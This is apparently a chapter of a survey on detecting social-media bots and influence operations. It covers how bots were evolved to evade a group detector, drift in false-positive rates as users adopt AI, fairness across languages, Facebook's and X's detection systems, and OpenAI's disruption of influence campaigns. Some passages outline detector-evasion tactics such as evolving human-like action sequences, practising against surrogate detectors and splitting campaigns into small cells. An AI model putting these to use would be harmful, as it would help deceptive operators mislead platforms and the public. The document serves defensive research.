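### Removing the synchrony

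Researchers developed group detectors to catch bots that look human when examined individually. An operator's next step is to make the group look natural too.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) used a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random changes and keeps the best results, to create bots that behave like real users. Each bot was a string of 2,000 actions in the "digital DNA" format. Real users share some runs of actions, so the algorithm scored each group of bots as a whole on whether its shared runs were about as long and as common as those of real users. After 20,000 generations, the overall similarity among the bots was within 3% of that among real users. Earlier methods of imitating people had missed by 49% or more.

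This attacker knew exactly how the detector represented behaviour and had 3,474 real accounts to copy, but never consulted the detector. When Cresci and colleagues mixed the evolved bots with real users, the digital DNA detector's precision dropped from 1.000 to 0.512 and its recall from 0.858 to 0.210. Its F1 fell from 0.923 to 0.298, and its accuracy was 50.5%. A second detector, based on the content of posts, performed poorly both before and after, with F1 scores of 0.435 and 0.480.

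The disguise had a flaw that appears only when one looks at the bots singly. Their behaviour was too random. Cresci and colleagues measured this by normalised entropy, which for three types of action is:

*H* = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the three types) / ln 3

Here *p* is the share of an account's actions that are of a given type. An account that posts, replies and retweets equally often has an entropy of 1. One with 65% original posts, 20% replies and 15% retweets has an entropy of 0.81. The evolved bots averaged about 1 and the real users 0.8, because people favour some actions over others.

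So a group check and an individual check together might have caught bots that escaped the group check alone. Cresci and colleagues proposed this combination but did not build or test it. An operator who heard of it could also make bots imitate the entropy, and the experiment does not show how hard it would be to satisfy both checks at once.

A simpler way for attackers to avoid synchrony is to split a campaign into small cells, as the detectability limits described earlier imply. Detectors that combine several types of action recover only part of the lost signal. Cresci lists small, loosely coordinated groups among the field's unsolved problems.

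### What evasion costs an operator

These experiments mostly measure what a well-informed attacker could do if evading detection were the only goal. Real operators have less information and also have to run a campaign.

Training a bot to evade a detector can require thousands of the detector's scores, which platforms do not publish. EvoBot's training used 1,024 examples in each of four rounds, and the detector had to score at least two candidates per example, for a total of more than 8,000 scores for a single community of users. On a real platform, operators learn mainly from suspensions, and they lose an account each time. Yang and colleagues argue that frequent probing would also attract attention, though they did not measure this on a platform. Operators can avoid probing by practising on a substitute detector, as Yang and colleagues did in their own attack, but this works only if the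 substitute resembles the real one. Public tools such as Botometer have also let operators practise this way, with the same uncertainty.

Disguise also reduces the number of campaign messages each bot can send. Suppose an operator wants 10,000 campaign messages a day from bots that post 20 times each. If the bots post nothing else, 500 are enough. If nine posts in ten have to be harmless, the operator needs 5,000 bots or must accept a tenth of the output. Language models have made the harmless posts easy to write, but the operator still has to register and maintain every extra account. Basic accounts cost little (Cresci cites a price of $12 for 1,000 fake followers), and convincing ones with a history and real contacts presumably cost more.

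The laboratory bots mostly avoided this trade-off. The genetic algorithm rewarded human-like sequences whether or not they spread a message, and EvoBot's feedback rewarded posts that passed as human, whether or not they persuaded anyone. Planted instructions carry a different risk, since readers might notice them and an ordinary filter could look for them. The bots trained in a simulation and later released among real people did have to win followers, but that experiment had no unadapted bots for comparison. Predicting how far real operators will go to evade detection would require knowing how much reach they give up for a given fall in recall, which none of these studies measures.

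Many known campaigns show little sign of such effort. The operators mentioned earlier registered accounts under nonsensical Hindi names, misspelled the name of the iPhone app they claimed to use, and let chatbots post their own refusals. Careless campaigns are the easiest to find, so these examples don't show that most campaigns are careless. But fox8 suggests that an operator may need little sophistication to evade detection. Botometer missed almost all of its accounts because they were unlike its training examples, and there is no sign that anyone had optimised them against it.

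This makes ordinary novelty at least as urgent a problem for defenders as deliberate attacks on the model. Regular retraining addresses it only when labels for the new accounts arrive in time. For instance, the large gain from retraining in the experiment among real people depended on labelled accounts from the same campaigns. Somebody has to find the first members of a new campaign by other means, and until then the operator has the head start that Cresci describes.

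## When ordinary users and platforms change

A detector can get worse even if attackers don't change their behavior. It learned what ordinary users look like from accounts labelled in the past, and people later change how they write, when they post and which tools they use. Mulahuwaish and colleagues list evolving social norms among the factors that make attacks on social networks hard to predict.

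In the earlier example, a detector screens a million accounts, 2% of them malicious, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If new habits among legitimate users double that rate to 10%, the detector still flags 18,000 of the 20,000 malicious accounts, so recall stays at 90%. But it wrongly flags 98,000 legitimate accounts instead of 49,000, and precision falls from 27% to about 16% (18,000 of 116,000 flagged accounts).

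This doesn't require everyone to change. If a share *a* of legitimate users takes up a new habit, then:

new false positive rate = (1 − *a*) × *f*₀ + *a* × *f*₁

Here *f*₀ is the false-alarm rate for users who keep their old habits and *f*₁ is the rate for those who change. If a fifth of users change, and the detector wrongly flags 30% of them and 5% of the rest, the new overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The users who changed would account for three fifths of the false alarms.

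### AI-written and AI-translated posts

TRACE-Bot uses machine-text scores because Wang and colleagues assume that AI systems generate the tweets of LLM-driven bots. That may well remain true, but many people now post machine-written text too, so such text has become weaker evidence of who runs an account.

Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, measured how common such posts are between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share of posts that the company classified as fully AI-generated:

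| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The sample was roughly a million posts that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past and agreed to share, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. People who install an AI detector may not see typical posts, and some must come from bots. But it is hard to believe that 41% of long LinkedIn posts come from malicious accounts.

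The best evidence on how individuals change comes from Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. They scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 for signs of AI writing, then compared the first and second halves of each regular poster's record. Posters whose AI scores clearly rose wrote 6.8% more words per post in the second half and posted 10.7% more often, while those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often. AI is probably not the whole explanation, since posters whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often.

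The fifth of authors who used AI the most put links in 12.3% of their posts, compared with 33.2% for the fifth who used it the least. They also more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. A detector that counts links might rate these authors less suspicious than before, while one that looks for frequent posting and formulaic requests might rate them more suspicious. Wu and colleagues did not run a bot detector, so these effects are inferences. Authors are unlikely to stop using AI on their own, because their AI-assisted posts got slightly more reactions and comments than their other posts.

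Machine translation is a less clear case because the content comes from a person but the wording doesn't. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, built a test of AI-text detectors for Kazakh from pages that existed before ChatGPT. In a final check of 52 supposedly human passages, five read like machine translation. Text reliably dated to before ChatGPT can therefore still be a poor example of unaided human writing.

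### Schedulers, labelled bots and personal agents

A bakery that schedules a week of posts for nine each morning leaves gaps between posts that vary only by seconds, much as a simple bot does. The platform may allow this kind of scheduling. According to *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2026), TikTok permits scheduling through its own tool but bans scripts that write fake comments or add likes. The paper's comparison covers the rules but not how many people use such tools, so readers cannot calculate from it how many false alarms schedulers cause.

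Starting to use a scheduler or chatbot can also make a genuine account look suspicious. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that genuine accounts neither repeat themselves much nor change drastically. An account whose owner adopts one of these tools might change abruptly in the first week and then become repetitive. An account sold to a spammer can show the same pattern, and the action history alone may not distinguish the two.

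Openly labelled bots are a separate source of false positives for a platform that wants to remove only deceptive accounts. X allows bots that inform, help or entertain, provided they follow its rules, and Ng and colleagues give the example of an account that posts news digests about COVID-19. Setting labelled accounts aside before the detector runs would avoid most of these false positives.

Personal AI agents, which post or reply for their owners, are the least measured change. In *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the link-sharing site Digg closed its app in March 2026, after AI agents and automated accounts flooded it with spam. She also cites the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which found in April that AI produced more web traffic than people did. Neither fact shows how many agents work for ordinary users.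 An agent that answers comments at 4 a.m. would remove the nightly pause that timing features rely on, but this effect is also inferred. With such an agent, the account would resemble the "cyborgs" that Cresci described, although it began as an ordinary person's.

### Changes made by the platform

Sometimes a platform changes how its users' posts read. LinkedIn offered an "enhance your post" tool that edited posts with AI, which probably made many honest users' posts sound machine-written. In the summer of 2026 it announced that it would replace the tool with a proofreader. Introducing the tool and replacing it could each change a text detector's false positive rate, even if no user chose to write differently.

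LinkedIn also added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", and Rogelberg reports that more than a million people clicked it in two weeks. These clicks record that readers disliked a style, so a detector trained on them as examples of fake accounts would learn to penalise honest people who use AI.

Paid verification undermines the rule of treating every verified account as human, which worked very well on TwiBot-20. After that data set was collected, the platform began selling the check mark and removed it from most previously verified users who did not pay. The rule would now pass any bot whose operator pays and flag a journalist who doesn't. These errors can occur even if users behave as before, because the meaning of verification has changed. The size of the effect on current detectors is unknown and depends on how heavily each one relies on verification.

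### Languages and communities

Differences between groups of users can cause the same errors as changes over time, because a detector's training data may not include the habits of every group. Ng and colleagues surveyed 51 bot detectors published from 2015 to 2024 and found that 94% were trained on data from X and 84% mainly on English posts. They also note that people in parts of Southeast Asia and Africa often use social media collectively or to earn money, which could make ordinary accounts look unusual to a detector trained on Western examples.

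The same study tested BotBuster on nine data sets. BotBuster's accuracy averaged 98.7% for users who wrote mainly in English and 96.9% for the rest. The real gap is probably smaller. The results row for cresci-rtbust-2019 repeats another data set's figures for non-English users, and its two language groups add up to only 68.5% of users. Without that row, the gap shrinks from 1.8 percentage points to 1.25.

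Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake became more common. If half of the tested accounts were human and all the extra mistakes were humans labeled as bots, the false positive rate for non-English users would be 2.5 points higher, but if the extra mistakes were all missed bots, it would be no higher. Researchers testing for fairness therefore have to report false positives separately for each group.

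A detector's overall false-positive rate can look stable even when the detector treats some groups unfairly. In an invented example, a detector wrongly flags 4% of legitimate users in a majority community and 14% in a minority that makes up a tenth of users, for a combined rate of 5%. With 90% recall and 2% malicious accounts in both communities, precision is 31% in the majority and 12% in the minority. The benchmark *BAID* (2025) found this general pattern in AI-text detectors, which had large differences between groups despite good average scores.

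Non-native speakers of English are the best-known case. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites 2023 research in which detectors systematically misclassified their writing as machine-made, and a newer test of 16 systems that found a similar tendency with learners' essays. But Ozaman cites a Czech replication that found no systematic bias, so the problem may depend on the language and the detector. Subject matter can also confuse the comparison, so *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares original and language-edited versions of the same text, which holds the author and content constant.

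Some measured gaps between groups of users are small. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by probably autistic users and 1.5% of posts by others. Some of the posts date from after 2020, so a few may have been AI-generated.

Communities also adopt AI at different rates. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined long Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 with a deliberately strict detector. The monthly share of machine-written comments reached 8.5% in a forum for teenagers but never exceeded 1.3% in the main politics forum, so a threshold that suits one forum may be wrong for the other.

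Sockpuppet detection carries a related risk of false accusation. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, found no demographic bias in authorship attribution when the true author was among the candidates. In a harder setting where errors were inevitable, the methods tended to attribute text to someone from the same demographic group as the true author. If an anonymous troll writes like a young woman, other young women are the most likely to be falsely accused.

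### Crowds that repost in unison

Fans and activists coordinate openly, and a co-action network links their accounts as readily as it links those in an influence operation. Sometimes a campaign includes both real supporters and bots. Fans used #ReleaseTheSnyderCut to campaign for a new version of a superhero film, and the studio later reported that bots had supplied a significant amount of the support. Using the hashtag therefore doesn't show whether an account was genuine.

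Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, show how much it can matter to judge coordination and content separately. They searched 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October to December 2023, and kept only the most similar 0.001% of account pairs. This left 541 accounts in 11 groups of at least six. They looked for misleading claims in 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. GPT-5.2 flagged 12, a researcher confirmed them, and all 12 came from three groups.

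| Group | What its members did | Misleading posts | Toxic language compared with other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian leadership | Retweeted accounts linked to Ali Khamenei | 6 | Slightly more |
| Fact-checking | Retweeted one Indian fact-checking organisation | 5 | Less |
| Indonesian news | Retweeted an anonymous news account | 1 | More |
| Hizb ut-Tahrir | Retweeted accounts linked to this Islamist movement | 0 | Most |
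| Ceasefire appeal | Pasted a Quaker lobby group's text | 0 | About the same |

Most of the other groups engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. A platform that treated all coordination as harmful would have acted against eight groups in which the researchers, using this test, found no misleading posts.

That test could miss some. Nobody checked the 179 posts that GPT-5.2 passed, and another group pasted a contested claim about a hospital explosion but did not retweet it often enough to count. Truthful or openly sponsored content doesn't prove the accounts are genuine. The accounts that pasted the Quaker appeal wrote almost nothing else, and Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of retweet bots may have promoted it.

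Toxicity did not reliably identify the groups that spread misleading posts. The fact-checking group used mild language and spread five misleading posts, while the most toxic group spread none. The correlation between toxicity and misleading posts was 0.32 and not statistically significant, though 11 groups are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Noticing drift and correcting for it

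The easiest thing to monitor is the share of accounts that a detector flags. In the opening example it rises from 6.7% to 11.6%. If a team knows the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*, it can work backwards to the share of accounts that are malicious:

malicious share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Before the change, the estimated share of malicious accounts is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. Afterwards, a team that still used the old false-positive rate of 5% would get 7.8% and conclude that malicious accounts had almost quadrupled. With the correct rate of 10%, the estimate is still 2%. The rise in flagged accounts is real, but the team needs fresh labels to determine whether attackers or ordinary users caused it.

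Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, apply a much more careful version of this correction to web pages. They estimate that 24% of pages in a large web archive contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They use pages from before 2022 as controls, since nearly everything a detector flags there is a false positive. Their model allows error rates to differ by language, type of website and text length, and to shift after the control period. A bot-detection team could do something similar, though old pages can't directly show how people's writing has changed since.

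Fresh labels for accounts take a lot of work to collect because malicious accounts are rare. Checking 400 flagged accounts would easily distinguish a precision of 27% from one of 16%. But measuring recall also requires finding the malicious accounts that the detector missed, and only about two in every 1,000 unflagged accounts are malicious. Checkers would have to examine thousands of accounts to find a handful of malicious ones, and some of those would probably fool them.

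Once the team knows the new false positive rate, the quickest remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose human and bot scores follow bell curves of equal width, and users' new habits have moved the whole human curve towards the bots. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 5% would cut recall from 90% to about 82%. The detector would wrongly flag fewer humans but miss more bots, and it would still separate the two less well than it did before the habits changed.

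Ozaman's results show that recalibrating a detector's threshold helps only if the detector already ranks machine text above human text. A detector trained on Kazakh text did so almost perfectly, yet at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24.4% when they were cut to 50 words. A threshold set on separate, full-length human text lowered the rate for the 50-word passages to 1.0%, but the detector then caught only 47% of passages from one Kazakh-built language model. Five detectors trained on English did far worse, and one flagged 81% of human passages. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of human text, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of machine text.

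Setting local thresholds takes many examples. Ozaman used 391 human passages, and calculates that with a sample this small, a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate could actually give anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. A platform would need a sample like that for every language or community it treats separately. Undetected bots can also distort a local baseline. If bots make up a tenth of a community and have its highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 5% of accounts will miss half of them.

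Examples written before ChatGPT are almost certainly not LLM-written, but they include none of the AI-assisted writing that now causes false alarms. Recent examples reflect current habits, but their labels are uncertain.

Retraining has the same problem. A platform might save money by using its past flags as labels, but in the opening example 84% of the accounts it flagged after the change were legitimate, so the new detector would learn to treat those users' habits as signs of a bot. Accurate labels also become outdated. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors for the web addresses that malicious software generates, a field in which attackers drive the change, and found that even models trained on recent data deteriorated within one or two years.

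Some methods are designed to adapt with fewer labels. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) describes several, including AdaBot, which aligns the features of new accounts with those of the training accounts. This should help if a new community differs only in posting more often or in another language. If it also contains more bots, aligning the features could make some of those bots look human.

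Until a team has reliable local labels, it can limit the harm from detection errors. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* recommends monitoring false positives by group where the data allow it and sending scores to human reviewers instead of punishing accounts automatically.

### Whether to look for automation at all

Researchers disagree about whether automation is the right target for detection. In the Botometer dispute, Cresci and colleagues define a bot by automation alone, which a researcher can investigate without judging anyone's politics. Gallwitz and Kreil also require malice, which is closer to what worries the public but much harder to observe.

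Automation becomes weaker evidence that an account is malicious as more ordinary users automate. In a hypothetical example, 60% of malicious accounts and 5% of legitimate ones use automation, and 2% of all accounts are malicious. An automated account then has about a 20% chance of being malicious. If the share of legitimate accounts using automation rises to 30%, that chance drops to about 4%, even though the malicious accounts have not changed. Any real increase in legitimate automation would also lower the chance.

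Looking for harm also has drawbacks. Elmas and colleagues simulated removing the 30 accounts that had most often retweeted the misleading posts. This eliminated 37% of those retweets, far more than removing the 30 busiest amplifiers of all widely shared posts. But the more effective strategy requires someone to identify the misleading posts first, which in a war can take weeks or remain disputed. It would also miss a sockpuppet that posts only true statements or sincere-sounding praise.

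Deception about who runs an account, or about its links to other accounts, is a more defensible target than automation or false content. Targeting it would catch sockpuppets but not a bakery that schedules its posts, and platforms wouldn't have to judge whether every claim is true. It would also catch dissidents who hide their names for safety, so a platform has to consider why someone is hiding. Such deception is hard for outside researchers to detect because the login and device records that best reveal a hidden operator usually belong to the platform. They mostly see regular timing, similar text and shared links, which helps explain why so many detectors look for automation and coordination even when their builders care about deception.

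Ng and colleagues ask platforms to define acceptable automation explicitly, since current rules mostly list what is forbidden. Clear definitions would give researchers better labels and let users know which tools are safe to use. They would not make forbidden uses easier to detect, and platforms would need to revise them regularly as people find new uses for AI.

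## How platforms and outside investigators use detection

Platforms seldom rely on a single detector to decide what happens to an account. They check the same account several times, with more evidence each time, and can reserve their harshest penalties for accounts with the strongest evidence against them. Outside investigators can't suspend accounts and see less of each one, but they can follow an operator from one service to another.

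### From registration to appeal

Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) divides fake-account abuse into three phases: creating the account, connecting it to real users, and using it to do harm. A platform can respond in each phase, and the consequences of a mistake differ by phase.

| Stage | New evidence | Typical response | If the platform is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
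| Registration | IP address, device, similar sign-ups | Refuse the account or set a test | A real person has to try again |
| First contacts | Whom the account approaches and who accepts | Limit requests or ask for a phone number | A newcomer makes friends more slowly |
| Regular activity | Posts, timing, links to other accounts | Show the posts to fewer people or demand identification | A user loses an audience, perhaps without noticing |
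| Human investigation | Records of a whole group | Suspend the group | Many people lose their accounts at once |
| Appeal | The user's explanation or documents | Restore the account or confirm the suspension | A real user stays locked out, or an operator gets back in |

A simple calculation shows why the threshold should differ at each stage. Let *p* be the probability that an account is malicious, *B* the benefit of acting against a malicious account, and *H* the harm of acting against a legitimate one. Acting does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means:

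*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

In an invented example, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) does 1 unit of harm and brings 10 units of benefit, so it is worth using above a probability of 9%. A permanent suspension does 400 units of harm and brings 100 units of benefit, so the threshold is 80%. If a quick appeal cut the harm to 100 units, the threshold would drop to 50%. A platform with a slow or careless appeals process should therefore suspend fewer accounts.

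*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) reported that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. An estimated 5% of monthly active users were still abusive accounts. Removal totals are a poor measure of success because an operator who registers a new account after each removal adds to the total every time.

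That quarter's figure works out to about 14 million accounts a day. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, there would be about 140,000 mistakes a day. In *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020) give this problem as the reason for testing suspected fakes before disabling them. At the time, Facebook might require the user of a flagged account to solve a CAPTCHA, confirm a phone number or prove their identity. After each test, a program cleared the account, disabled it or chose another test. Facebook could set harder tests for accounts that its classifier rated more likely to be fake.

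The share of accounts that pass a test does not show whether the test works. Suppose 1,000 flagged accounts include 100 real people, and 90 of the people and 180 of the fakes pass, for a pass rate of 27%. Two new versions of the test both lower the rate to 17%. The first lets through 88 people and 82 fakes, which is a clear improvement. The second lets through 20 people and 150 fakes, so 80 of the 100 real people fail.

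To tell such cases apart, Kozlov and colleagues watched the accounts for a while after they passed the test. A collection of decision trees then classified each account as abusive, benign or "empty", meaning it had not yet done enough to judge. Precision was above 70% and recall above 60% for all three classes, which was too low for automatic bans but good enough to compare two versions of a test. The team also kept a small share of users on the old version after each change, and comparing them with the other users revealed three cases in which attackers had adapted.

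Empty accounts are especially difficult to deal with because someone may be saving them to sell. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts on sale at 11 marketplaces for a total of over $64 million, an average of roughly $1,700 each. A buyer gets an account that has already passed the early checks, so a platform has to keep checking for signs such as a sudden change of device and country.

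Reducing an account's reach is milder than suspending it and gives an operator less feedback, since the account still seems to work. But legitimate users can't appeal a penalty they don't know about. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for demoting posts as well as for removing them, with an exception for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. Users have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software.

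Successful appeals also give a platform examples of its own false positives. These examples are a biased sample, because a casual user may leave without appealing, while a determined operator appeals for every account.

### Two systems from Facebook's past

Facebook has described some of its older detectors in detail. Its current ones may work differently.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presented SynchroTrap, which looked for accounts that acted similarly at about the same time over a sustained period. It resembles the co-action networks described earlier, but a platform can also link accounts through data that outsiders never see, such as a shared IP address. SynchroTrap measured the similarity of two accounts by dividing the number of matching actions by the total number of distinct actions, counting each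 match once. If one account has 50 actions, another has 40, and 30 of them match, the similarity is 30 / (50 + 40 − 30) = 0.5. The system then grouped accounts with high similarity.

Facebook used SynchroTrap in five applications on Facebook and Instagram. Cao and colleagues reported that it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns in one month. The campaigns averaged over 1,700 accounts each, so these results provide little evidence about small cells, which are probably much harder to find given the detectability limits.

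Facebook built Deep Entity Classification (DEC) to find accounts that its other defences had missed. Xu, Goossen and colleagues reasoned that an operator controls how many friend requests an account sends but not how many its friends send. DEC therefore calculated more than 20,000 features for each account, many of which summarised the behaviour of its friends and of accounts further away in the network.

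So many features need a great many labelled examples, and human labels are expensive. DEC's developers solved this in two stages:

1. A neural network trained on a large number of rough labels, which came from simple automatic rules for spam, malware and other types of abuse. It learned to compress each account's features into a short list of numbers.
2. For each type of abuse, a set of decision trees trained on those short lists and a small number of careful human labels.

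DEC ran for more than two years and led Facebook to act against hundreds of millions of accounts. The developers compared these accounts with an estimate of the abusive ones that remained and concluded that Facebook had about 27% fewer abusive accounts than it would have had with its other methods alone. This figure is more informative than a benchmark score because it concerns the live platform, although only Facebook had the data to check it. The developers saw no sign that attackers had adapted to the new features.

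### What each side can see

Platforms have evidence of where accounts connect from. Someone who runs many accounts can't remove this evidence by writing posts carefully, but they can route their connection through another country.

| Evidence | Platform | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses, devices, login times | Yes, for its own service | No |
| Refused friend requests, private messages | Yes, except encrypted messages | No |
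| Public posts and profiles | Yes | Yes, if the platform allows enough access |
| The same persona on other services | Only public traces and tips | Yes, where it is public |
| Websites and company records behind a campaign | Yes, if staff look | Yes |

Six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections show how platform and outside investigations complement each other. Twitter had technical evidence linking three of the networks to China and three to Iran. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) studied the networks' posts without that evidence. One supposed advocacy group, 10Votes, had a public page listing its other profiles. The researchers used that page and a matching username to find related accounts that were still active on TikTok and Reddit.

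Several of these cases began with a tip. An industry partner alerted Twitter to the 10Votes network, government partners flagged another, and the security company Mandiant had already written about a third. Twitter then looked for technical traces on its own service. A classifier may be only one of several ways to find the first account in a network, and the platform's records help find the rest.

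Technical evidence has limits too. The indicators for one network pointed to both Iran and Israel. DiResta and colleagues warn that a skilled operator can fake a location, and that even a true location does not establish that a government was involved.

A court can give investigators access to some of a platform's data. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 X accounts in an AI-assisted bot farm. It said that Russia's state broadcaster RT had developed the bot farm and that the country's security service had operated it. Investigators without court-ordered access can still find very large networks if the operators are careless. Reset's *Under the Radar* describes one set of connected networks with more than 340,000 fake Facebook pages and questions why Meta had not detected such basic automation.

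### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X singled out 200 of them for posts that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy, such as claims that data centres were driving up household electricity bills (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*).

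The announcement shows that X's staff believed these accounts belonged together and were inauthentic. X can see logins and devices, so that belief deserves some weight. But only one account in a thousand was posting about AI and energy, so the figure of 200,000 accounts is the size of the bot farm, not of the campaign against data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the audience they reached or what the other accounts were doing.

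X did not publish an error rate either. If 1% of the 200,000 accounts belonged to real, unconnected people, that would be 2,000 accounts, ten times as many as the 200 in the headlines. It is also unclear how many accounts X removed, because the statement TechRadar quotes describes X's general policy of suspending accounts that break its authenticity rules and gives no number.

The claim has some independent support. In June, OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) had described a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who produced comments and comic strips about the same subject. Probably inauthentic accounts on X then posted them. X's 200 accounts also used cartoons. This makes a Chinese campaign on the subject more credible, but neither company has shown that the accounts were the same, and unrelated operators often choose the same targets. Both companies also have an interest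 in the debate, since OpenAI depends on new data centres and X's owner, Elon Musk, builds them too.

Twitter handled a case of similar size differently in 2019. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Twitter identified 936 core accounts in a Chinese state-backed operation against the Hong Kong protests and separately suspended about 200,000 spam accounts around them. Readers could therefore tell which accounts Twitter was describing as state-backed. Twitter also published the core accounts' posts.

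Zhang also quotes a January 2026 post in which Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, claimed that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts. Bier gave no data for this estimate, but if it was right and the bot farm came from that pool, the farm made up 2% to 4% of it.

### Detection by an AI provider

A company that runs a chatbot sees a different part of a campaign, including the drafts, the instructions and sometimes the office paperwork. In the data-centre case, the operators asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and to polish work reports. One report covered how to build trustworthy personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, which few social platforms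 could learn from posts and logins.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that most of the detectors in earlier sections would probably have missed. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. They wrote most of its material themselves, so detectors that look for bots or machine-generated text would have had little to detect.

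Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT for documents about wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to infer that they controlled the centre and were not just observing it. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, adds that the operators' updates to their bosses tied Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it.

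The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An investigator who looked only at social media would have missed the articles, which were the more successful part of the campaign.

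An AI provider can't track text once an operator copies it, so it has to search public posts for matches. Banning the ChatGPT accounts also leaves the social media accounts in place unless the platforms act. If an operator runs an open model on private computers, a provider has no prompts to examine.

### Buying fake engagement

Outside researchers have no complete list of a platform's fake accounts, but they can buy fake likes or followers for their own posts or accounts, then count how many disappear.

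In 2020, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, bought fake engagement to test how well platforms detect it. For €300 it got 323,202 views and 14,566 comments, likes and shares on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. Four weeks later, more than 98% of the total remained. Because 96% of the purchase was views, the share of comments, likes and shares that remained, more than 80%, is a better guide to how much the platforms missed. The platforms' performance may have changed a great deal since then.

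Such a test has a known correct answer, but it covers only the sellers the researchers chose and doesn't measure false positives. It could also make a platform's defences look worse than they are if the platform ignores fake likes when ranking posts but leaves them in the visible count.

Investigators can use decoy accounts to find a service's customers as well as to measure removal rates. In an earlier project on Instagram, researchers enrolled decoys with five services that sell automated activity. Some services made their customers' accounts like and follow one another. Others used a customer's account to like or follow strangers, hoping the strangers would do the same in return. Once the researchers knew each service's pattern, they could look for its other customers. Many such customers are real people who have handed over control of their accounts, so a platform that treated every match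 as a fake account would wrongly ban them.

### Access to data

For several years, Twitter and other platforms gave researchers the posts from networks they had removed. According to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026), the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. DiResta, who worked on the analyses, recalls that they sometimes supported a platform's account of an operation and sometimes did not.

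Most of this arrangement has since ended. X stopped giving researchers free data access in 2023. In 2024, Meta replaced CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, with a more restricted library. Stanford wound down most of the observatory's work the same year. DiResta describes the takedown X announced in August as its first public one in years. Without the posts, outsiders can't check whether the accounts acted together, and developers of detectors have no new labelled operations to test on. This is one reason so many of the studies described earlier still use operations from 2018 to 2021.

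Politics contributed to the collapse. Under Secretary of State Sarah Rogers has described an election project started by the observatory as a channel for government censorship. DiResta, who helped run the project, replies that a State Department centre sent it 15 relevant tips in 2020. She says the project considered nine worth passing on, and the platforms made their own decisions. DiResta is defending her own work, but she has linked to the full documents so that readers can judge.

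Some investigations continue, but they now depend more on what investigators can collect themselves. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list of cases, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour*, includes a September 2026 study of Matryoshka, a campaign that targeted regional elections in Germany.

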